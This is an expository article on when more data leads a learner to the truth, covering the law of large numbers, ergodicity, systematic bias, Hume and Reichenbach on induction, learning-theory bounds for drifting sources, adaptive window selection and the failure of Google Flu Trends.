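# Whether more data makes a learner converge to the truth under drift or systematic bias

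## What it means for more data to lead to the truth

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is any procedure that turns data into an estimate, a belief or a prediction. A person counting rainy days, a polling formula and a neural network are all learners. Under certain conditions, a theorem called the law of large numbers supports the common assumption that a learner with enough data ends up with the truth. Roughly, the process that produces the data has to stay the same, and the errors in the data have to cancel out. If the process changes, or if the errors are all in the same direction, a learner can stay wrong no matter how much data it collects.

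People have long assumed that more data leads to the truth. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, whose proof of the first version of the law of large numbers appeared in 1713 in *Ars Conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing"), remarked that even the most foolish person knows by instinct that more observations mean less danger of error. Chris Anderson made a much bolder claim in the 2008 magazine essay *End of Theory*: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

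To state the claim exactly, it helps to keep two things apart. The target is the true value or fact that the learner is meant to find. The data source is the process that produces the observations, including the way people measure, select and record them. Write $\theta$ for the target and $\hat\theta_n$ for the learner's estimate after $n$ observations. The estimate is consistent if, for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

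$$P(|\hat\theta_n - \theta| > \varepsilon) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

An estimate is consistent if, for any margin of error, however small, the probability that it misses the target $\theta$ by more than that margin goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The definition concerns only the limit, so a consistent estimate can still be badly off after a thousand observations. Seeing an estimate become steadier doesn't show that it is consistent, because it might be converging to a value other than $\theta$.

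### The law of large numbers

The simplest learner averages its data. Suppose someone reads a thermometer $n$ times and gets $X_1, \dots, X_n$. The readings are independent, and each has the same expected value $\mu$ (its probability-weighted average) and the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the expected squared distance from $\mu$). By the law of large numbers, the average $\bar X_n = (X_1 + \dots + X_n)/n$ converges to $\mu$ as $n$ grows.

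The proof for this case is short. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the readings has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X_n) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt n$, is the standard error: the typical distance between the average and $\mu$. If single readings scatter by 2 degrees, the average of 100 readings scatters by 0.2 degrees and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. (Precision is expensive. Halving the standard error takes four times the data.) Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance, then finishes the argument, because

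$$P(|\bar X_n - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2},$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

The argument uses independence in only one step. The variance of a sum includes the variance of each reading and a covariance for every ordered pair of readings, and independence makes the covariances zero. There are $n(n-1)$ covariances but only $n$ variances, so if the readings tend to err together, the covariances soon dominate and the variance of the average does not shrink to zero, no matter how large $n$ gets.

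Finite variance, however, is assumed only to simplify this proof. The average of independent readings from one distribution converges to the expected value whenever that value exists and is finite. Some distributions have no expected value, such as that of the tangent of an angle chosen uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees. The average of a million such numbers is exactly as erratic as a single one.

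Without the modern proof, Bernoulli worried that more observations might bring a learner to, say, three-quarters of certainty about a ratio and never beyond. His standard example was an urn, and a 1704 letter in Leibniz and Bernoulli's *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing* describes one with twice as many white pebbles as black. Someone who doesn't know the ratio draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Bernoulli proved that there is no ceiling, because enough draws make it as probable as anyone likes that the observed ratio will fall between 199:100 and 201:100, or within any narrower limits around two to one. By the standard-error formula and the usual bell-curve approximation, odds of a thousand to one on the limits of 199:100 and 201:100 take about two million draws.

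### What the data source has to be like

Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are identically distributed if each possible outcome has the same probability for both. Statisticians call observations with both properties "i.i.d.", and draws from Bernoulli's urn are the standard example.

Most real records are not i.i.d. Today's temperature, for example, depends on yesterday's. Stationarity is a weaker condition that allows such dependence. A source is stationary if the joint probabilities for any run of consecutive observations are the same whenever the run starts. Every i.i.d. source is stationary, but observations from a stationary source can depend on each other to any degree. For example, if a sequence strictly alternates between 1 and 0 and a fair coin decides which comes first, each term determines all the others, yet the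 sequence is stationary and its average converges to 1/2.

Stationarity alone is not enough for the law of large numbers to hold. Suppose someone has two bent coins, one that lands heads 30 percent of the time and one that lands heads 70 percent of the time. They pick one at random with equal chances and toss it forever. Before the pick, every toss has a 50 percent chance of heads, and the probabilities for any run of tosses are the same whenever the run begins, so the source is stationary. But the proportion of heads converges to 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the pick, and not to 0.5.

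The variance calculation shows where the earlier proof fails. All the tosses share a coin, which gives every pair of them a covariance of 0.04. The variance of the proportion of heads after $n$ tosses works out as

$$\frac{0.21}{n} + 0.04.$$

As the number of tosses grows, the first term approaches zero. The second term does not change, and its square root, 0.2, is the distance from 0.5 to either coin's rate.

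The missing condition is ergodicity. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes*, a textbook chapter on economic time series, defines it using invariant events. Roughly, an event is invariant if moving forward in time along the sequence never changes whether it holds. "The 30 percent coin was picked" is invariant because if it holds at the first toss, it holds at every later one. A stationary source is ergodic if every invariant event has probability zero or one, which rules out any permanent fact that chance could have settled either way. By Birkhoff's theorem, the average from any stationary source with a finite mean converges with probability one to $E(X \mid \mathcal I)$, the expected value given the invariant events. If the source is also ergodic, this equals the plain expected value $E(X)$, as in the familiar law of large numbers.

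A single record, even an infinite one, can therefore leave some things unknown. Tossing one coin forever reveals how often it lands heads, but nothing about the odds with which somebody picked it. Learning those odds would require seeing more coins picked.

The two-coin case is close to the ordinary situation of anyone learning from data. A learner who tosses a coin to find its rate is in effect holding one of many possible coins without knowing which, and wants the average of the tosses to converge to the rate of that particular coin. Theorems about Bayesian learners, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, start from the same setup.

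No theorem can settle whether an actual record comes from a stationary source. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, stress that the law of large numbers is a property of the i.i.d. model, and that it is a separate hypothesis about the world that frequencies in the data at hand will stabilise. They cite empirical work by Gorban, who found frequencies that fail to stabilise even over very long periods of observation, and similar findings in climate science. In the first model they study, observations are independent but each may have its own probabilities, so the running frequency of an event may have no limit.

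For example, a machine could toss the 30 percent coin ten times, the 70 percent coin a hundred times, the 30 percent coin a thousand times, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. The running proportion of heads would eventually swing between about 0.34 and 0.66 forever, more and more slowly. Somebody who looked only during the middle of a long block might well think it had settled.

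### Settling, and settling on the target

The claim that enough data reveals the truth combines three questions. The first is whether the estimate settles as data accumulates. The second is whether it settles on a property of the data source or only on an accident of the particular data recorded. The third is whether that property is the one the learner is trying to estimate.

The block machine's running average never settles. A learner that froze its answer after the first ten readings would settle immediately, but its answer would depend on the chance results of those ten readings. In the two-coin case, the average settles on the rate of the coin in play. That rate is the right target for a gambler betting on that coin, but for someone who wanted the mean rate of the two coins, the average will stay off by 0.2 even with more data.

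Birkhoff's theorem and the law of large numbers address the first two questions, but not whether the property is the target. The $\mu$ in the law is the expected value of the *readings*, and the proof doesn't involve the temperature of the water. To conclude that $\mu$ is the water's temperature, we also need the premise that the readings are right on average, which has to come from knowledge of the thermometer.

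It is useful to split the error accordingly. Suppose the thermometer sits in a tank whose temperature at reading $t$ is $\theta_t$, and that each reading is

$$X_t = \theta_t + b + e_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is random error, which varies from one observation to the next and averages out. The constant $b$ is systematic bias, error that leans the same way every time. The temperature itself may also drift, meaning that it changes while the readings come in. (Drift can equally affect the instrument, or the relation between what a learner observes and what it wants to predict; a changing target is just the simplest case.) If the learner reports the plain average as the temperature now, at reading $n$, its error is

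$$\bar X_n - \theta_n = \bar e_n + (\bar\theta_n - \theta_n) + b,$$

where the bars stand for averages over all $n$ readings. The three terms on the right are random error, error from drift, and systematic bias.

Suppose single readings scatter by 1 degree, the thermometer reads half a degree too high, and the water warms by a thousandth of a degree between readings.

| Readings | Typical random error | Error from drift | Systematic bias | Drift and bias together |
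|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | −0.50 | +0.50 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −5.00 | +0.50 | −4.50 |

Only the random error shrinks with sample size. The bias stays the same, and the error from drift grows because a longer record includes older readings, from when the water was colder. At a thousand readings, the drift and the bias happen to cancel almost exactly, so someone who checked the method at that point would wrongly conclude that it was accurate. At ten thousand readings, a learner who applied the $\sigma/\sqrt n$ formula to the observed scatter would report a standard error of about 0.03 degrees, even though the estimate was off by 4.5 degrees.

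The expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n + (d_n + b)^2$, where $d_n$ is the error from drift. For a fixed target, $d_n$ is zero, so the expected squared error approaches $b^2$ as $n$ grows, and more data from the same source cannot bring it below $b^2$. The bias $b$ can come from an instrument or from which cases get into the data.

Statisticians also call an estimate "biased" when its expected value differs from the target at a given sample size. That kind of bias can be harmless because it can shrink as the sample grows, whereas the systematic bias $b$ does not depend on $n$. For example, dividing the sum of squared deviations in a sample by $n$ instead of $n-1$ gives a variance estimate whose expected value is $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance. The estimate is too low by a tenth on average with ten observations, but the error is negligible with ten thousand, and the estimate is consistent.

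### Hume, Reichenbach and the future

Bernoulli wanted to apply the urn argument to human life, with diseases in place of pebbles. Leibniz objected in December 1703 that, because "new diseases continually inundate the human race", no number of observations of past deaths can determine what will happen later. Bernoulli replied that if diseases multiply over time, people must make new observations, and that anyone who used current figures from London or Paris to work out how long the ancients lived would be badly wrong. This reply is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because the theorem applies only while the urn stays the same, and the draws alone do not guarantee how long that will be.

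Leibniz's second objection was that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so the observed positions of a comet cannot by themselves determine its path. Bernoulli again gave ground, admitting that such conjectures would be flimsy without assuming that the curve is simple. In both exchanges, the assumption he needed came from outside the data.

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), made the difficulty completely general. All inferences from experience suppose that the future will resemble the past. What could support that supposition? Pure logic can't, Hume argued, because "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". Experience can't either, since any argument from experience already takes the supposition for granted. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the supposition the Uniformity Principle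 and sets the argument out as a dilemma, with one horn for each kind of support. (It is disputed whether Hume meant that such inferences are unjustified or only that reasoning is not what produces them. Hume was happy to go on making them.)

Stationarity is a statistical assumption similar to the Uniformity Principle. It allows individual outcomes to vary and requires only that their probabilities stay the same. But Hume's own example is closer to drift, since the bread that nourished someone yesterday may look and taste the same today while its "secret powers" have changed.

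Hume observed that people draw a conclusion from a hundred similar cases that they would not draw from one, although each of the hundred is no different from the one, and he said he could not find the reasoning that makes the difference. The variance argument supplies part of that reasoning, since the mean of a hundred independent readings of a stable source has a tenth of the standard error of a single reading. But the argument assumes that the source is stable, and Hume was asking what justifies that assumption.

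The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker kind of justification. In his *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, the aim is to find the limit that the relative frequency of an event approaches in a long sequence. The rule of induction is to project the frequency observed so far and correct the projection as observations come in. If the limit exists, then by definition the observed frequency eventually stays within any chosen margin of it, so a learner who keeps applying the rule will get within that margin and remain there. If no limit exists, the rule will not find one, but neither will any other method. So the learner has nothing to lose by using the rule. Reichenbach's *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* compares the learner to a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

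The argument is valid but proves less than it seems to. Henderson and Schurz (2021) collect the main objections in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*. The most serious one for a learner with finite data is that the argument gives no rate of convergence. After any number of observations, the observed frequency may still be as far from the limit as possible. The law of large numbers does give a rate, $\sigma/\sqrt n$, but only under assumptions about probabilities that Reichenbach was trying to do without.

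For the same reason, the argument does not favor the rule it was meant to justify, projecting the observed frequency, over every other rule. A rule that adds 0.4 to the observed frequency for the first million observations (capping the result at 1) and nothing afterwards also converges to the limit. Reichenbach answered that projecting the observed frequency is simpler and carries the smallest risk. That may well be true, but it is a different argument from the one about limits.

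What counts as success also depends on the learner's aim. Schurz points out that finding a limiting frequency is different from predicting what happens next. With a fair coin, the rule converges on 1/2 but still gets only half of the individual tosses right, and its forecast for the share of heads in the next ten tosses will typically be off by about 0.16. A genuine clairvoyant would do far better. Reichenbach responded that we could use induction to discover the clairvoyant, by keeping a record of successful predictions. Schurz has developed this into a theory of "meta-induction", in which a learner applies induction to the track records of competing methods. He argues that the resulting method is provably optimal among those the learner has access to.

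Because nobody observes an infinite sequence, Reichenbach proposed working with a "practical limit", a value that the frequency converges to within a number of observations people can make. Reichenbach acknowledged that such a sequence may diverge afterwards, so a learner can find the practical limit shortly before the frequency moves away from it.

None of this addresses systematic bias, because the frequency in Reichenbach's argument is the frequency in the record. If a clerk writes down one tail in ten as a head, the recorded frequency of heads for a fair coin tends to 0.55, and the rule of induction will converge to 0.55.

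Some methods can predict well even when there is no limit to find, so the other half of the defence, that every method fails without a limit, holds only for methods that try to find one. The machine with ever longer blocks has no limiting frequency. But a learner who looked only at the last fifty tosses and bet on whichever side was ahead would be right nearly 70 percent of the time, which is about the best anyone could do even if they knew which coin was in play.

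## Drift: when the thing being learned changes

The learner that bet on the last fifty tosses did well by ignoring almost all of its data. Any learner whose source drifts has to decide how far back its data should go, because old observations reduce random error but describe the source as it used to be.

### Kinds of drift

Suppose a doctor predicts from a patient's symptoms, $x$, whether the patient has flu, $y$. If more elderly patients start coming in, the distribution of symptoms, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of flu given any set of symptoms, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes. For example, $P(y)$ rises when the flu season starts, but flu causes the same symptoms as before, so $P(x \mid y)$ doesn't change. In concept drift, the relation between symptoms and flu changes. For example,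 a new strain might cause a cough without a fever, so that the same symptoms now indicate a different diagnosis.

In practice these overlap. Say that 80 percent of flu patients have a fever and 10 percent of other patients do. If 5 percent of all patients have flu, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.30. In the flu season, when 30 percent of patients have flu, the probability is 0.77. Only the frequency of flu has changed, but "fever means flu" has gone from usually wrong to usually right. (A doctor who knows the new frequency can work out the new probability without studying a single new patient.)

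A change in the inputs can also make a rule less accurate, even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts animals into mammals and birds by looking for wings. Its accuracy falls if bats, which are mammals with wings, become more common in the pictures.

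Any of these changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A hospital may change its admission rules overnight, a population ages over decades, and the flu season comes back every year. Instruments also drift, sometimes in ways that no one can detect from the data, and facts in language models' training text go out of date.

### What the full-history average converges to

Take the tank from the previous section, with an accurate thermometer this time, so that there is no systematic bias. The readings are independent, each scatters around the temperature of the moment, $\theta_t$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the learner averages all of them. The variance of the average is still $\sigma^2/n$, so Chebyshev's inequality still applies, and the average gets arbitrarily close to

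$$\bar\theta_n = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_n}{n}.$$

The full-history average is therefore a good estimate of the average temperature so far. How well it estimates the current temperature depends on how the temperature has changed.

If the water jumps once, from 10 to 12 degrees after the first thousand readings, and then stays at 12, the average does converge to 12, but slowly. After $n$ readings, the first thousand still pull it down by $2000/n$ degrees, which is one degree at 2,000 readings and a tenth of a degree at 20,000. If single readings scatter by 1 degree, a learner who discarded the first thousand would have a standard error of a tenth of a degree after only a hundred new ones.

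If the temperature swings between 5 and 25 degrees with the seasons, the average converges to about 15. More years of data make that figure more precise, but it is still up to 10 degrees off in midsummer and midwinter.

The steady case is the worst of the three. If the temperature rises by $\Delta$ at every step, a reading taken $k$ steps ago is too low by $k\Delta$, and averaging over $k = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$ gives a lag of

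$$\frac{\Delta(n-1)}{2}.$$

For the tank in the previous section, with $\Delta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 1$, this gives a lag of about 5 degrees after 10,000 readings and about 10 degrees after 20,000.

### How much of the past to use

The obvious remedy is to average only the latest $r$ readings. Their random error is $\sigma/\sqrt r$. For the error from drift, suppose only that the target moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, in either direction. Then every temperature in the window is within $\Delta r$ of the current one, and so is their average. Adding the two gives a bound on the typical error:

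$$B(r) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r} + \Delta r.$$

The first term falls as the window grows and the second one rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$r^* = \left(\frac{\sigma}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3},$$

and putting this back into the bound gives

$$B(r^*) = \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r^*}} \approx 1.89\,(\sigma^2\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

In the tank, $r^*$ is $500^{2/3}$, or about 63 readings, and the bound is about 0.19 degrees.

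| Latest readings used | Random error | Bound on drift error | Sum of the two | Actual lag if the water warms steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 10.01 | 5.00 |

The bound is conservative because it must hold for every path the temperature might take. If the water warms steadily, the lag is half of $\Delta r$ or slightly less. The best window is then about 126 readings, which gives a typical error of about 0.11 degrees.

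The total number of readings, $n$, does not appear in $B(r^*)$. Once the record is longer than the best window, collecting more history changes nothing. What would help is slower drift or less noise, and even they help only through a cube root: to halve the error, the drift has to be eight times slower. (Taking readings more often also works, since the water then moves less between one reading and the next.)

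Under drift, even a cleverer method than a plain average can't guarantee an accurate estimate, however many old readings it has. Suppose two tanks were both at 20 degrees until a hundred readings ago. Since then one has warmed by 0.001 degrees per reading and the other has cooled at the same rate, so they are now 0.2 degrees apart. All the earlier readings have the same probabilities in both tanks, so even ten million of them can't help identify which tank the thermometer is in. The last hundred differ so little compared with the noise that the best possible test picks the wrong tank 28 percent of the time, if the noise follows a bell curve. An estimate within 0.1 degrees of the truth would identify the tank. Any learner's estimate must therefore be off by 0.1 degrees or more at least 28 percent of the time in at least one of the two tanks.

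### The theory of slow drift

In computer science, Helmbold and Long (1994) worked out the same trade-off for learners that classify things, in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*. At each step in their model, the learner gets a randomly drawn case, predicts a yes-or-no label, and is then told the correct label. The rule that determines the labels may change between steps, but the old and new rules must disagree on at most a fraction $\Delta$ of cases.

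Helmbold and Long's algorithm discards examples beyond a certain age and predicts with whichever rule disagrees with the fewest remaining ones. It keeps the chance of a mistake below $\varepsilon$ so long as the drift rate $\Delta$ is at most about $\varepsilon^2/d$, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. The VC dimension, $d$, measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination, which is 3 for straight lines dividing a plane. Helmbold and Long also proved that for two common types of rule, flat boundaries and boxes, no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times $\varepsilon^2/d$, even with unlimited computing power. They did not expect convergence, since "the learner may receive only a single example before the target changes".

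Their result implies that the best achievable error is about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$. The tank example gave a cube root instead because of noise. With perfectly accurate labels, $r$ examples determine a rule to within an error of roughly $d/r$, which falls much faster than $1/\sqrt r$. Minimising the total error, $d/r + \Delta r$, over $r$ then gives a square root.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions on how fast the distribution of the examples may change. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, took up Bartlett's models but dropped the assumption that some candidate rule gets every label right. They measured drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. They proved that a learner can come within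 $\varepsilon$ of the best available rule if the distribution changes by no more than about $\varepsilon^3/d$ per step, again up to a logarithm, and that a rate of that order is necessary. Solving for $\varepsilon$ at a drift of $\Delta$ per step gives $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, the same cube root as in the tank example, with $d$ in place of $\sigma^2$.

Ignoring constants, with $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$, the square root is 0.01 and the cube root is about 0.05, nearly five times as large.

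Barve and Long also studied the case where only the inputs drift, while a fixed rule determines the labels without noise. In this case, any algorithm that agrees with all the examples so far reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ if the inputs change by at most about $\varepsilon^2/d$ per step. The algorithm doesn't need to discard old examples, because their labels are still correct.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied how limits on computing power affect learning under drift. They considered linear classifiers whose labels are wrong at random, with a probability that may vary from case to case but stays below some limit under one half. With unlimited computing power, the extra error still scales with $\Delta^{1/2}$ despite this noise. Their fast algorithm, which relearns the classifier from successive blocks of roughly $\Delta^{-2/3}$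 examples, has an extra error that scales with $\Delta^{1/3}$. They give evidence, based on a standard conjecture about which problems are hard, that no fast algorithm can do better. At a drift rate of one in a million, the extra error would be 0.001 with unlimited computing power and 0.01 with the fast algorithm, leaving out constants and the dependence on the other parameters.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

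The formula for the best window requires $\Delta$, which learners rarely know. As Mazzetto and colleagues point out, a learner who overestimates the drift uses too little data and has more random error than necessary, while one who underestimates it uses stale data. The drift is also hard to estimate from the record, because the source may change at every step and the learner sees only one observation from each version.

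Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift. The algorithm starts with only the latest observation. At each stage it compares the estimate from the latest $r$ observations with the estimate from the latest $2r$. If they differ by no more than four times the bound on the random error with $r$ observations, it doubles the window and compares again. Otherwise, it stops and keeps $r$.

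This works because doubling the window cuts the random error by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and the drift error it adds is at most the distance between the estimates the two windows would give without noise. The learner can measure that distance, up to some random error. Doubling is safe if the measured distance is small, but a large one means that the source has moved appreciably within the last $2r$ steps, so any longer window may contain a drift error at least comparable to the random error at $r$.

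In the tank example, with $\sigma/\sqrt r$ as the bound on random error, the averages of the latest 256 and the latest 512 readings typically differ by 0.13 degrees. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so the algorithm doubles the window to 512. The averages of the latest 512 and the latest 1,024 readings typically differ by 0.26 degrees, which is above the new threshold of 0.18, so the algorithm stops at 512. It reaches this window without using any prior information about the drift. The typical error is about 0.26 degrees, more than twice the 0.11 degrees that the best window would give, but much smaller than the full-history average's error of 5 degrees.

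The general guarantee has the same character. With high probability, the error is within a constant factor of

$$\min_{r \le T}\left[\frac{C}{\sqrt r} + \max_{t<r}\lVert P_T - P_{T-t}\rVert\right],$$

apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. $T$ is the number of observations, $C$ depends on how complex the learning problem is, and the second term is the greatest distance between the current source, $P_T$, and any version of it within the window. The distance counts only differences that matter to the rules under consideration. If nothing has drifted, the second term is zero, the algorithm goes on doubling, and the error shrinks towards zero almost as fast as it would for a learner who knew that the source was stable. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved a matching lower bound for classification. For any pattern of drift limits (provided the resulting error is not too large) and any algorithm,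 some sequence of sources within those limits forces an error of the same order.

The method assumes that the observations are independent, but not necessarily identically distributed. It also assumes that the random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt r$ for all candidate rules at once, with constants that the learner knows. Finally, the learner must be able to compute the distance between the two windows. For classification, this means flipping the labels in the newer half of the data and finding the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the result, which is computationally hard for many kinds of rule. Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation is enough, though the guarantee is then weaker.

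Later work relaxes some of these requirements. In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, Mazzetto (2024) considers a learner who estimates how often each of many categories occurs, such as the products that customers buy from an online shop. The earlier method needed a fixed list of categories of known size, which doesn't suit a shop that keeps changing its stock. The new method estimates the random error from the data and works even when the list changes or is infinite. The method by Mazzetto and colleagues for drifting labellers needs no correct labels. It chooses its window by how often the labellers agree, but it assumes that their errors are independent given the true label and that each labeller is right more than half the time.

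The same exponents appear in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026), which is about generative models that learn to sample from a changing distribution. When the distribution is a bell curve with a slowly moving mean, the total excess loss over $T$ rounds is at least of order $T^{1/3}V^{2/3}m^{-2/3}$, where $V$ is the total movement of the mean and $m$ is the number of samples per round. If the mean moves by $\Delta$ per round, then $V = T\Delta$ and the loss per round is at least of order $(\Delta/m)^{2/3}$. This is the square of a cube root, as expected if the loss is a squared error. More samples per round lower this bound, but more rounds do not.

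Many people use simpler drift detectors, programs that compare two stretches of data, called windows, and raise an alarm when they differ. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains that large windows may cause a detector to miss rapid changes, and small ones gradual changes. Some detectors adjust the window size automatically, but *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that the vast majority leave it to the user.

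### Does drift make the truth unreachable?

The lower bounds apply to the worst case among all the ways a source might drift at a given rate, and many actual changes are more benign. The bounds therefore do not imply that a learner can never converge on a drifting target.

If a drifting target settles to a fixed value, even the full-history average eventually converges to it, as in the tank that jumped once. A target that keeps moving forever can also be learnable if it moves more and more slowly. Suppose the temperature after $t$ readings is $\ln t$, the natural logarithm, which grows without limit but by only about $1/t$ at each step. The full-history average ends up permanently lagging by 1 degree. But if the learner averages only the latest $n^{2/3}$ of $n$ readings, the lag is about $n^{-1/3}/2$ and the random error is $\sigma n^{-1/3}$, so both go to zero as $n$ grows. At a million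 readings, with $\sigma = 1$, the window is 10,000 readings long, the lag is 0.005 and the random error is 0.01.

Drift may repeat in a cycle. A learner who keeps a separate average for each month of the year will converge on each month's typical temperature, provided the seasons themselves stay the same. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a simpler case in which the labels in two small regions flip back and forth in turn. The source changes by $\Delta$ at every step, but its past states are all within $\Delta$ of its current one. Methods that assume the changes add up will use a short window and can guarantee only an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$. The doubling algorithm lets the window grow, and its error bound approaches the order of $\Delta$. For $\Delta = 0.001$, the bound is roughly 0.001 instead of 0.1.

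The drift may instead follow a rule. If the learner knows that the water warms at a constant rate, it can fit a straight line to the whole record and read off the line's final value. The standard error of that value is about $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, or 0.02 degrees after 10,000 readings, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows. The old readings are useful again because they help determine the slope. The two-tank argument does not apply here, since neither of those tanks had a constant rate throughout. But the estimate now depends on the warming rate staying constant, and if the heater switches off, the fitted line will keep rising for a while.

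In each of these cases something stays fixed (the eventual value, the cycle or the slope), and the learner converges by learning it. Drift rules out convergence when it continues at a constant pace in directions the past does not predict. In the extreme case, as Helmbold and Long observe, a fresh coin toss at each step decides whether the correct label is "yes" for everything or "no" for everything, so no algorithm can expect to be right more than half the time.

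In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) aimed to assume nothing about the source of the data except that learning is possible. Each input $x$ has a correct, noise-free answer $f(x)$, and the function $f$ is unknown but never changes. But the inputs can come from any process, however unstable. A learner succeeds if its average loss goes to zero in the long run, whatever $f$ is.

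For learners who see a finite number of answers and then have to manage without more, Hanneke found exactly which processes permit this. Take any sequence of sets of inputs $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ that shrinks until nothing is left in all of them. Write $\hat\mu(A_k)$ for the share of inputs that fall in $A_k$ in the long run (strictly, the upper limit of that share, because it may never settle). Learning is possible if and only if

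$$E[\hat\mu(A_k)] \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

for every such sequence. Roughly, the inputs must not keep escaping into new territory. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … fails the test because every input is new, and the answers for old numbers reveal nothing about the next one. All stationary processes pass. So do many processes without stable frequencies, including the machine that switched between two coins in ever longer blocks, because it has only two possible outputs and a learner soon sees both.

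A learner who keeps receiving correct answers can cope with more drift than one who stops receiving them. Suppose the input is 1 once, then 2 twice, then 3 four times, with each number repeated twice as often as the last. A learner who stopped receiving answers early on would keep meeting numbers it had never seen. One who hears the correct answer after each prediction makes at most one mistake per number, so the share of its predictions that are wrong goes to zero.

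As in Reichenbach's defence of induction, a learner whose rule succeeds whenever success is possible loses nothing by using it. Unlike his argument, this one distinguishes good rules from bad. Hanneke constructed such a rule for learners who keep seeing new inputs without answers. He also proved that, for inputs such as real numbers, no such rule exists if the learner must freeze its predictions after training. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, later constructed one for learners who keep receiving answers. It is a variant of the method that copies the answer of the most similar past case. The popular version, which combines the answers of the $k$ most similar cases, does not always succeed when success is possible.

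Hanneke proved that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process permits learning, so the learner has to assume that it does. These results show that a learner can still learn under almost any drift in the inputs, but they assume that the function $f$ is fixed, so they do not cover drift in the relation between inputs and answers, which the cube-root bounds address.

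### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the popularity of certain web searches to estimate what proportion of doctor visits were for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which draw on data from laboratories across the country but usually appear about two weeks late. Google's engineers had so many searches to work with that random error was not the problem.

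*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the service's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50 percent too high at times in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figures. Purely random errors would have made the estimates too high only about half the time. The actual errors also depended on the season, and one week's error helped to predict the next week's.

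The most common explanation was that a media panic in the 2012–13 season led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that the panic may have contributed, but it does not explain why the estimates had been too high for more than two years. Earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not had the same effect on the model.

They think Google's own changes to its search engine were more likely responsible. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu might be steered towards searches for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Both changes would produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu, which is concept drift that Google caused while improving a different product.

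The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The long run of overestimates started two months after the first of these announcements, and the researchers found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely tracked the errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, and the researchers had to rely on a public tool that offered only national data, whereas the original model used regional data.

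A third explanation, unrelated to drift, is coincidence. The engineers had picked the search terms that best fit 1,152 data points from 50 million candidates, so some were bound to match by chance. They had to remove several by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. Coincidental matches probably explain why the first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. They are a less convincing explanation for the later errors, because they would make the estimates unreliable but give no particular reason for them to be too high for two years.

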